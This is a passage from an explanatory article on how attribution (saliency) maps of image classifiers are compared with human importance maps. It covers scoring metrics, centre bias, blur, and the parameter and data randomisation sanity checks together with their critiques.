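If the network's share is zero where the human share is not, the result is infinite. Software adds a tiny constant to prevent this, but the penalty is still severe. AUC, the chance of correctly picking which of two locations was fixated, penalizes faint values in the wrong places much less. In the example, the network gets three of the four possible pairs right. NSS is similar but also reflects how large the values are. The first region is 1.34 standard deviations above the map's mean and the third is 0.45 below it, which averages to 0.45.

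*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) showed that no single map does best on all the scores, even when the exact probability of a fixation at every pixel is known. A map of the probabilities themselves does best on NSS, while a blurred version does best on Pearson correlation and KL divergence. A network's ranking can therefore change even when what it relies on stays the same.

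### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a correlation of 1 is not a sensible target for a network. Researchers usually divide by the agreement between people:

alignment score = network–human correlation ÷ human–human correlation

Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players in half at random 1,000 times and found an average rank correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. DenseNet121, the best-matching standard network in their study of 84, scored 38% of that, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25.

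This ratio does not measure the share of features that the network has in common with people, or the share of variation in human maps that the network explains. Linsley and colleagues call the same kind of ratio a fraction of human "variability", but explained variation depends on the square of a correlation, and 0.38 squared is about 0.14.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers calculate it. Two individual ClickMe players agreed at 0.58 instead of 0.66, and using 0.58 as the ceiling would raise DenseNet121's score from 38% to 43%. Neither 0.58 nor 0.66 is a true upper limit, because both come from comparing noisy human maps, and a noise-free map could do better. By a standard formula from test theory, halves that agree at 0.66 imply a reliability of (2 × 0.66) ÷ (1 + 0.66) ≈ 0.80 for the full average. A noise-free map could then reach a correlation of √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with that average,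 and using this as the ceiling would lower DenseNet121's score to 28%. The order of the networks would stay the same, because all their scores are divided by the same number.

Networks have exceeded such ceilings. In Das and colleagues' data, three people's maps for the same question had an average rank correlation of 0.623. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a network to reproduce these maps, and it reached 0.668. For gaze, the best model in Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge's *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) had an average AUC of 0.891 across five datasets, while predicting each viewer from the other viewers gave 0.885. The networks can do this without being more human than people because they learned what is typical of many viewers, and a good estimate of the typical viewer can predict a person better than a map from a few other people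 can.

An agreement score also has to be compared with the score that unrelated maps would get. When Linsley and colleagues compared two players' maps of different pictures, the average correlation was still 0.18. Blur and a shared preference for the centre can both produce such agreement.

### How blur raises a score

Suppose a picture is a single row of ten squares, where the human map marks only the fourth square and the network's map marks only the fifth. The Pearson correlation between the maps is −0.11. Spreading each mark evenly over its own square and the two neighbouring ones makes the maps overlap in two squares and raises the correlation to 0.52.

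Some blur is reasonable, because neither an eye tracker nor a mouse is accurate to the pixel. But if the fourth square held a dog's eye and the fifth its ear, blurring the maps would hide that the person and the network relied on different things. Blur also affects comparisons between attribution methods, because Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth and gradient maps are speckled.

Langlois and colleagues dealt with this by blurring the maps from each combination of network and method by whatever amount made them most similar to the human maps. This makes the comparison between rough and smooth maps fairer, but each score is then the best that blurring can achieve. To check that they had not simply fitted the blur to their 25 pictures, the researchers chose it on half of the pictures and tested it on the rest. The highest correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.72 compared with 0.73. This check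 addresses overfitting, but blurring still removes detail from the maps.

### Centre bias

Photographers put their subject near the middle, and viewers tend to look there anyway. A blob in the centre of the frame, the same for every picture, is therefore a good guess at where people look. In the free-viewing data of Bylinskii and colleagues, the blob had an AUC of 0.78, while a map of one person's fixations predicted where the other viewers looked with an AUC of 0.80. On KL divergence, where lower is better, the blob did better (1.24 against 6.19) because one person's map is blank in many places where others looked. Pearson correlation separated the two better, with 0.38 for the blob and 0.53 for the one-person map.

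The simplest control is to report how well such a blob scores. Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps as the blob, and only 42 of their 84 networks matched individual ClickMe maps better than that average did.

A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after accounting for the centre. With invented numbers, suppose a human map and a network's map have a correlation of 0.5. The human map's correlation with a plain centre map is 0.6, and the network's is 0.7. Then:

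partial correlation = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.08 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.14

Most of the apparent agreement came from centre bias. If both correlations with the centre had been 0.2, the result would have been 0.48, close to the original 0.5. The correction can also remove real agreement. If a dog is in the middle of the picture and both the person and the network rely on it, some of their agreement will be counted as centre bias.

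*Shuffled AUC* changes the comparison points instead. Ordinary AUC compares fixated places with places drawn from anywhere in the picture, while shuffled AUC compares them with places people fixated in other pictures, which are also mostly central. A map that only predicts the centre then scores about 0.5, the same as chance. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that this penalises any model that deliberately includes the centre bias, even though people do tend to look at the centre.

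These corrections can overturn a ranking, as happened when Das and colleagues compared their human maps with the attention weights of two networks that answer questions about pictures. A stacked attention network gave one map per question. A hierarchical co-attention network gave separate maps for the question's words, its phrases and the question as a whole. As a baseline, the researchers added an older program by Judd and colleagues, which has no access to the question and predicts where people look when they view a picture without a task.

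The baseline won easily. But its maps had a correlation of 0.877 with a plain centre map, and the human maps had one of 0.458. So Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre and calculated the scores again:

| Map | Rank correlation, all human maps | After removing centre-biased maps |
|---|---|---|
| Judd gaze prediction | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
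| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |

The gaze predictor fell from first place to last, and the whole-question map moved into first. The word map rose from last to second, but its leads over the two maps below it are within the margin of error.

This correction left only human maps that pointed away from the centre or had no relation to it, so it penalised central predictions as well as removing their advantage. That is probably why the gaze predictor's score became negative, and it may have lowered the networks' scores too. The low scores in the last column are therefore better evidence of how the maps rank than of how closely any of them matches people.

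Much later, *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared two newer networks with the same human dataset and found rank correlations of about −0.20. It used a different kind of map for the networks, so the drop from 0.26 doesn't show that networks have become less like people.

**A plain centre map against modern gaze predictors.** The problem persists with current programs. *Human versus Computer Vision* tested six gaze predictors on 83 news photographs, which 2,993 American adults had viewed at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. The table gives ordinary AUC on a laboratory dataset, then ordinary and shuffled AUC on the news photographs, with the highest shuffled AUC at the top:

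| Map | Laboratory | News photographs | News photographs, centre-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from other viewers | 0.912 | 0.735 | 0.547 |
| UNISAL | 0.878 | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| TranSalNet-Dense | 0.881 | 0.689 | 0.541 |
| TranSalNet-Res | 0.879 | 0.688 | 0.540 |
| DeepGazeIIE | 0.905 | 0.692 | 0.534 |
| Spectral Residual | 0.678 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fine-Grained | 0.643 | 0.549 | 0.513 |
| Plain centre map | 0.828 | 0.715 | 0.502 |

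On the news photographs, a map that did not depend on the picture scored better than all six programs before the correction and worse than all six after it. The correction also changed the order of the four neural networks, moving DeepGazeIIE from first to last and UNISAL from last to first.

Webcam imprecision probably does not explain why the centre map led the networks for viewers at home. The webcams had a median error of 3.72 degrees, compared with 0.76 in the laboratory, but the centre map also led among the tenth of viewers whose gaze was recorded most precisely. Unusually central gaze does not seem to explain the result either, because only 46% of gaze at home fell in a central circle, compared with 67% in the laboratory, where all four networks beat the centre map.

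The corrected scores are low even for the human reference. A map from other viewers of the same photograph scored only 0.547, so the best possible gain over the centre map was probably not much more than 0.045. UNISAL gained 0.041, so by this measure it appears nearly as good as the map from other viewers, although it scores below the centre map on ordinary AUC.

An alignment score for a classifier also means little without the score of a centre map on the same pictures. Even a perfect correction for the centre of the frame would leave another bias. Borji and Tanner (2015), in *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations*, found that people also tend to look near the middle of individual objects, wherever these are in the picture. They outlined the objects in 60 pictures and divided each object into ten rings of equal area. For 200 of 311 objects,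 more than half of the fixations fell in the inner five rings. The pictures deliberately contained no people or animals, whose most interesting parts are often at one end. A network that only located an object and highlighted its middle could therefore agree with a fixation map, even after correcting for the frame's centre, without using any of the details by which people recognise the object.

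## Do attribution maps depend on what the network has learned?

Ordinary photographs have no known correct attribution map for comparison, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes an easier test. The test replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognise a bird, so a map of what it used to recognise the bird should change too. If the map looks the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

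Sarpong and Commey call passing such a test necessary but not sufficient for a method to be right. The plain gradient passes, for example, yet it highlighted the uninformative square in the BlockMNIST pictures.

### Replacing the weights

The *parameter randomisation test* compares maps of the same picture before and after someone randomises the network. In its cascading form, it has four steps:

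1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.

The last layer turns the network's features into class scores, so replacing that layer first already makes the answers random. A map that stays the same after this step can't explain the answer, although it may still reflect what the earlier layers detect.

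In the layer-by-layer form, researchers randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained to see which layers a map depends on. For instance, a map that changes only when the first layer is randomised depends on simple patterns such as edges, not on how the network combines them into objects.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both forms of the test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, randomising its weights in 17 blocks. They also tested a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions, each trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On the digits, the small convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the network without convolutions was 98.7% accurate. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution, and a uniform one gave the same results.

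The researchers measured similarity in four ways:

- Spearman correlation between the maps with their signs removed, so that strong negative evidence counts the same as strong positive evidence.
- Spearman correlation with the signs kept.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
- The correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

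They used the last two measures only for ImageNet, because these suit natural photographs. As a check, they compared maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

### Which maps changed

The methods differed sharply. One of them, *guided Grad-CAM*, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail to the blurry Grad-CAM map. The table includes a later correction to the guided backpropagation results, and its last column describes a second test, which uses shuffled labels.

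| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate areas |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Object still visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes until the lower layers are random, and still resembles the picture | Changes, but still highlights most of the object |

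Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomization tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. Randomizing one layer at a time gave results that agreed with those from cascading randomization. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the images used in these experiments confound the results.

Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks, but the evidence was mixed. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation, so it would have failed too by that measure alone. This is probably because two soft blobs can get a high SSIM score even when they highlight different places.

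Later experiments confirm that the choice of measure matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to a vision transformer that produces its own importance maps. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. But the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same values up to an overall scale, was 0.963. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, which kept the cosine similarity high whichever patches they highlighted.

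*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the cascading test on 565 ImageNet pictures and found the opposite disagreement between measures for LIME and KernelSHAP. These two methods divide a picture into segments of similar pixels and estimate each segment's importance by removing segments in many combinations. On a convolutional network and a vision transformer, their maps kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after randomisation, but the rank correlation was low. The segment outlines come from the picture, so they stay in place when the importance scores change. Failing the methods on HOG alone would be wrong here, because the scores did depend on the weights.

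### A correction for guided backpropagation

The original paper reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised. Part of this result came from a bug that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction alongside their code, reporting that the maps don't depend on the higher layers' weights, but that randomising the lower layers distorts them, though they still resemble the picture.

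The correction weakens the claim that these maps are independent of the network. The maps still don't explain why the network assigns a particular label, because they are insensitive to the layers that distinguish between labels. The same bug may also have affected the paper's most striking example, in which guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a trained network and a completely random one.

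### Why the verdict on integrated gradients depends on signs

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply gradients by pixel brightness. Randomising the weights scrambles the gradients but leaves the brightness unchanged, so the picture remains visible in the map.

Suppose four pixels have brightness values of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Their gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the trained network, and −1, −1, 1 and 1 in a randomised one. Gradient times input then gives:

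| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Randomised network | −8 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

If we ignore the signs, both maps are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and their rank correlation is 1, which suggests that the map didn't depend on the weights. If we keep the signs, the correlation is −0.2, which suggests that the map depended on them heavily.

Real gradients vary in size as well as sign, so real maps agree less closely than these. To see how much the brightness contributes, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers and compared the products. The picture's structure dominated both products, especially when the picture was mostly black, as handwritten digits are.

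Researchers had already disagreed about this. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about: "Local Explanation Methods…"*. Using 50 MNIST digits, they traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

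Two choices raised the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks. The first was to remove the signs of the scores. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0. The second was to include black pixels, which always score zero against a black baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, so any two maps of it agree on most pixels, whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero.

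When they left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the last layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. To explain the remainder, they multiplied the digits by random numbers instead of gradients, which gave a correlation of 0.42. So the remaining agreement seems to have come entirely from the picture's brightness rather than from the network.

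They also pointed out that the usual way of drawing a map discards useful information, such as the sum of the attributions, which by completeness tracks the network's score. That sum shrank towards zero as the network became more random, but stretching every map to the same range of brightness hid the change. Adebayo and colleagues, whose full paper reports results with and without the attributions' signs, replied that such properties don't affect how people perceive the finished picture.

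Both sides are right, because they are judging different things. The signed values from integrated gradients depend on what the network has learned. An unsigned heat map of the same values may mainly reflect the input image, and a viewer could easily mistake a map from a network with random weights for a real explanation. On Inception v3, the signed correlations for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly identical, so only the unsigned measures distinguished the three methods.

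The unsigned version is often the relevant one for comparisons with people. A human importance map has no negative values, so researchers have to remove the signs from a network's map or discard its negative part. If they remove the signs, bright objects on dark backgrounds will tend to get high values even if the network has learned nothing, which could raise the alignment score.

### Training on shuffled labels

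The *data randomisation test* shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network has to memorise its answers, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same new pictures for both.

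This test checks more than whether a map is sensitive to the weights. A network trained on shuffled labels has weights that are far from random, but it can't have learned what makes a digit a 0. If its map highlights the same strokes as the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing why those strokes mean "0". In the paper's medical example, if maps of CT scans stayed the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

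Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations because the digit was still clearly visible.

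### The edge detector

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply, without any training or connection to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for Inception v3 and found that it looked strikingly similar to several of them. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's output by SSIM, and they were also the methods least sensitive to randomisation.

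The edge detector's output can also look like a good explanation. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, most of the edges belong to the bird, so the output outlines its beak, eye and wings. Such a map seems plausible to someone who expects a network to use those parts, but that is no evidence that it is faithful.

A map that resembles an edge drawing may still depend on the network. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for a set of pixels that is enough to preserve a network's output, and its maps can look like those of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the maps for a trained network and a fully random one had a Pearson correlation of only 0.28. The area selected in both maps was 4% of the area selected in at least one.

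### Why an untrained network can pick out edges

A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides a single filter over the picture, applies a ReLU to each result, and adds everything up. For a picture with a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights:

zᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁

output = Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the filter's result when it is centred on pixel i. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Write aᵢ = 1 if zᵢ is positive and aᵢ = 0 if it is not. Pixel i contributes to three results: it is the left-hand pixel for zᵢ₊₁, the middle one for zᵢ and the right-hand one for zᵢ₋₁. Adding the three effects gives its gradient:

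∂output/∂xᵢ = w₋₁aᵢ₊₁ + w₀aᵢ + w₁aᵢ₋₁

The pixel values themselves have dropped out. The gradient depends only on the weights and on which of the three nearby ReLUs are on. For an ordinary picture and a filter of 3 by 3 weights, the sum has nine terms, and the gradient depends on the nine nearest ReLUs:

∂output/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ wₖₘ aᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₘ, where k and m run from −1 to 1

In an evenly lit area, zᵢ is the brightness times the sum of the weights. Its sign is therefore the same in every such area, whether dark or bright, and so is the gradient. Near an edge, some ReLUs may switch on or off, which changes the gradient there.

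An example signal, (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3), has one step in the middle. The filter (−1, 0.2, 0.5) fits inside it only when centered on positions 2 to 5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter result z | | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.9 | |
| ReLU on? | | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

At position 3, for example, the filter covers the values 1, 1 and 3, so z = −1 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 0.7. Pixel 3 is the middle pixel for this result and the left-hand pixel for the next one, so its gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The gradient is nonzero only for the four pixels around the step, so a map of it would mark the edge even though the filter is untrained.

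If we reverse the signs of the filter and extend the signal in both directions, the flat parts have a gradient of 0.3 instead of zero. The four pixels around the step have gradients of −0.7, −0.5, 1 and 0.8, so the edge still stands out.

The gradient will not show every edge. If the signal stepped from 1 to 1.1, the original filter would stay off everywhere, so the gradient would be zero. A filter with only positive weights would stay on everywhere, which would also hide the step. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers, but their derivation covers only one layer.

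### How guided backpropagation reconstructs the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with many random filters and a last layer that gives each filter's output a random weight for each class. They proved that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the picture itself, whichever class it is meant to explain, while the ordinary gradient is approximately random noise.

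The explanation starts with a single patch of the picture. The ReLUs switch on only for filters that respond positively to it, which is about half of them. These filters differ in most ways, but they all partly match the patch. When we average them, their differences cancel and the patch remains:

average = (c ÷ √(2π)) × (y ÷ ‖y‖)

Here y is the patch as a list of pixel values, ‖y‖ is its length as a vector, and c is the standard deviation of the random weights. Filters that are off count as zero in the average.

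Suppose four filters, (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−2, 1) and (1, −2), are applied to a patch of two pixels, both with a value of 1. Their outputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so only the first two filters are on. Neither of these looks like the patch, but their sum is (1, 1), which is the same as the patch.

The ordinary gradient doesn't recover the picture in this way, because it multiplies each filter by its weight in the last layer. About half of those weights are negative, so the filters tend to cancel out. If the network had two copies of every filter, with weights of 1 and −1, the gradient for the patch would be (0, 0). Guided backpropagation would still return (1, 1), because it discards the negative signals. With random weights the cancellation is less exact, so the gradient contains noise. Guided backpropagation recovers the patches, and the overlapping patches add up to something close to the whole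 picture.

The same reasoning explains why even the ordinary gradient found the edge in the one-filter network. That network adds up its results, in effect giving each a weight of 1, so there is nothing to cancel.

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient produced noise. In a random network without convolutions, both methods produced noise. Each unit in that network responds to the entire picture instead of a small patch, and reconstructing so many pixels takes far more units. Even on a smaller version of the picture, a network without convolutions that had 70,000 units gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

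Training changes the maps that guided backpropagation produces, but it doesn't make them explain the label. In VGG-16, trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the picture. The missing patches are often background, which makes the map look more like an explanation. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the layers after them, the map hardly changed. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry. The maps therefore depend on which patterns the convolutional layers pass on, but hardly on what the final layers do with them, which agrees with the corrected results of the sanity checks.

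The researchers then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same despite the new label. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps did.

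These findings matter for comparisons with people, because in a leading one the best-matching maps came from this family of methods.

### Other methods with the same fault

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on more methods that, like guided backpropagation, replace the ordinary backward pass with their own rules. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all failed, including several common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The exception was DeepLIFT, which tracks how differences from a reference image pass through the network.

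For the methods that send back only positive evidence, the cause is repeated averaging. Each layer shares out the evidence from the layer above among its own units. Imagine two units in every layer, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its evidence to the A below it and 30% to the B, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. Now compare a class whose evidence starts entirely in A with a class whose evidence starts entirely in B:

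| Layers passed | Class starting in A: shares of A and B | Class starting in B: shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 3 | 58%, 42% | 56%, 44% |

After three layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such steps generally approach a single fixed pattern, so the last layer can change the strength of the map but not what it highlights. Negative evidence can prevent this, which is why the ordinary gradient and DeepLIFT don't have the problem. When the researchers changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative evidence no longer mixed, it developed the same fault.

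In their example, a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, one of the failing methods gave practically the same map for "cat" as for "dog". They suggest that few people had noticed because most test pictures contain only one kind of object. A map that highlights that object looks right whatever class it is supposed to explain.

### Checks on object detectors

An object detector names the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both to three detectors, and made maps for the label and for the position of each side of the box.

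Besides SSIM, they used a visual score based on 15 detections. A combination gained or lost a point on each of six questions, such as whether the randomised detector's map still looked like an edge drawing, still highlighted only the object in question, or had a new texture. A combination that gained any point got one more, so the maximum was 7. The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the originals:

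| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, and that modern detectors such as EfficientDet-D0 are easier to explain. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but the choice of method made a large difference on Faster R-CNN.

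Guided backpropagation gets a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because, as the paper explains, that detector contains no ReLUs. The method's special rule for ReLUs therefore never applies, and it computes something close to the ordinary gradient. The score is little evidence of how guided backpropagation performs on networks with ReLUs.

The low score on Faster R-CNN came partly from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the maps when the weights were random. The pattern also raised SSIM, even though its centre moved across the picture. The paper interprets this inconsistently. It says all the methods pass the parameter test because the maps did change, but it also describes Faster R-CNN as failing.

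For the data randomisation test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used sonar images of marine debris and a version of the SSD detector. They gave the objects random labels, added noise to the box positions, and trained the detector until it reached a mean average precision of 80% on the training images. None of the methods failed the test. For some objects, however, the maps differed only in intensity and texture, so they suggest running the checks separately for each class.

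## How much do the sanity checks prove?

Guided backpropagation does badly on the parameter randomisation test but well on occlusion tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the two tests on three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For the occlusion test, the researchers took the 30 regions that a map scored highest and replaced them, one at a time, with a blurred copy of the same region. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the label should fall quickly. The score fell faster with maps from guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation than with maps from the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods on the randomisation test.

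The occlusion result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring that object lowers the score, so a map that merely picks out the object would do well. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces unnatural pictures and that the result depends on what replaces the hidden regions. But they found two faults in the randomisation test that could explain the disagreement. Most of the team had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, many forms of which fail the test, so they were not neutral, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

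### Why pure noise gets the best score

The first fault lies in how the test measures similarity. For a small window of two maps, the structural similarity index is:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c) ÷ (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)] × [(2σ₁₂ + d) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two maps in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and c and d are small constants. The covariance, σ₁₂, is positive if the maps tend to be bright in the same places. It is the only term that depends on whether the maps agree pixel by pixel.

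Suppose both maps have the same average and a variance of 0.04, and d is 0.0009, a usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. If the covariance is 0.02, SSIM is 0.0409 ÷ 0.0809 ≈ 0.51. If one map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero and SSIM drops to 0.0009 ÷ 0.0809 ≈ 0.01. The randomisation test counts low similarity as a good result, so a program that generated new random numbers for every map, without using the network, would do as well as possible.

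Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. The same holds for the Spearman correlation, and a version based on squared differences has the same weakness, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues had confirmed that noise scored close to zero on all their measures, but treated this as a sign that the measures worked.

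This matters for real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply between neighbouring pixels that they resemble noise. When a gradient map changes after randomisation, the low similarity comes partly from the new weights and partly from this noise-like variation, and the score can't be used to separate the two. On the squared-difference measure, two unrelated maps with a mean of zero get a score of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients both scored close to 2.

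### Why a faithful map should keep some of its shape

The second fault concerns the order of randomisation. The cascading test starts at the last layer, so for most of the test the lower layers are still trained. Call the features that these layers compute φₖ, and let g be the function that the random upper layers apply to them. By the chain rule, the gradient for pixel i is:

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂g/∂φₖ) × (∂φₖ/∂xᵢ)

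If the trained layers don't respond to pixel i, every ∂φₖ/∂xᵢ is zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it, grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, while facial features and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

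Strong features also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives ten features with a value of 10 and ten with a value of 1, and multiplies each by a random weight. If the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is:

P = ½ − arctan(K ÷ γ) ÷ π

K is the ratio of the feature values, here 10, and γ is the square root of the ratio of weak features to strong ones, here 1. The chance is about 3%, and it rises to only about 9% with 90 weak features. The proof covers a single unit, but the maps for whole networks fit the same pattern.

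Some networks, such as ResNets, change even less because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, and the maps barely changed. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the network was still doing much the same thing.

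The argument about skip connections applies mainly to randomising one layer at a time, because the cascading test scrambles the class scores at its first step. A faithful map should keep some of its shape in the cascading test, but nobody has worked out how much, so there is no principled similarity score above which a method should fail.

None of this fully removes the doubts about guided backpropagation. Neither fault affects the evidence that its maps hardly differ between classes, because that evidence came from trained networks.

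### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

A method can also appear to fail because of the pictures used to test it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a random network may respond most to whatever stands out. In an MNIST picture, this is the digit, which a trained network should also use. The saliency maps for the two networks can then look alike even if the method is faithful. Most ImageNet pictures could have the same problem because they show one centred object.

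They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on, so a comparison on one task can't isolate the effect of the weights. Their remedy is to compare maps of a picture x across several tasks t, weighted by how likely the picture is to come from each:

effect = Σₜ [map from network trained on t − map from random network] × P(t | x)

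They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture:

- In the first, a network had to tell whole digits from digits with one half deleted.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, each picture combined two small photographs in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the other photograph was irrelevant. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

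On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the third, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one not trained on the task highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well, so these tests gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

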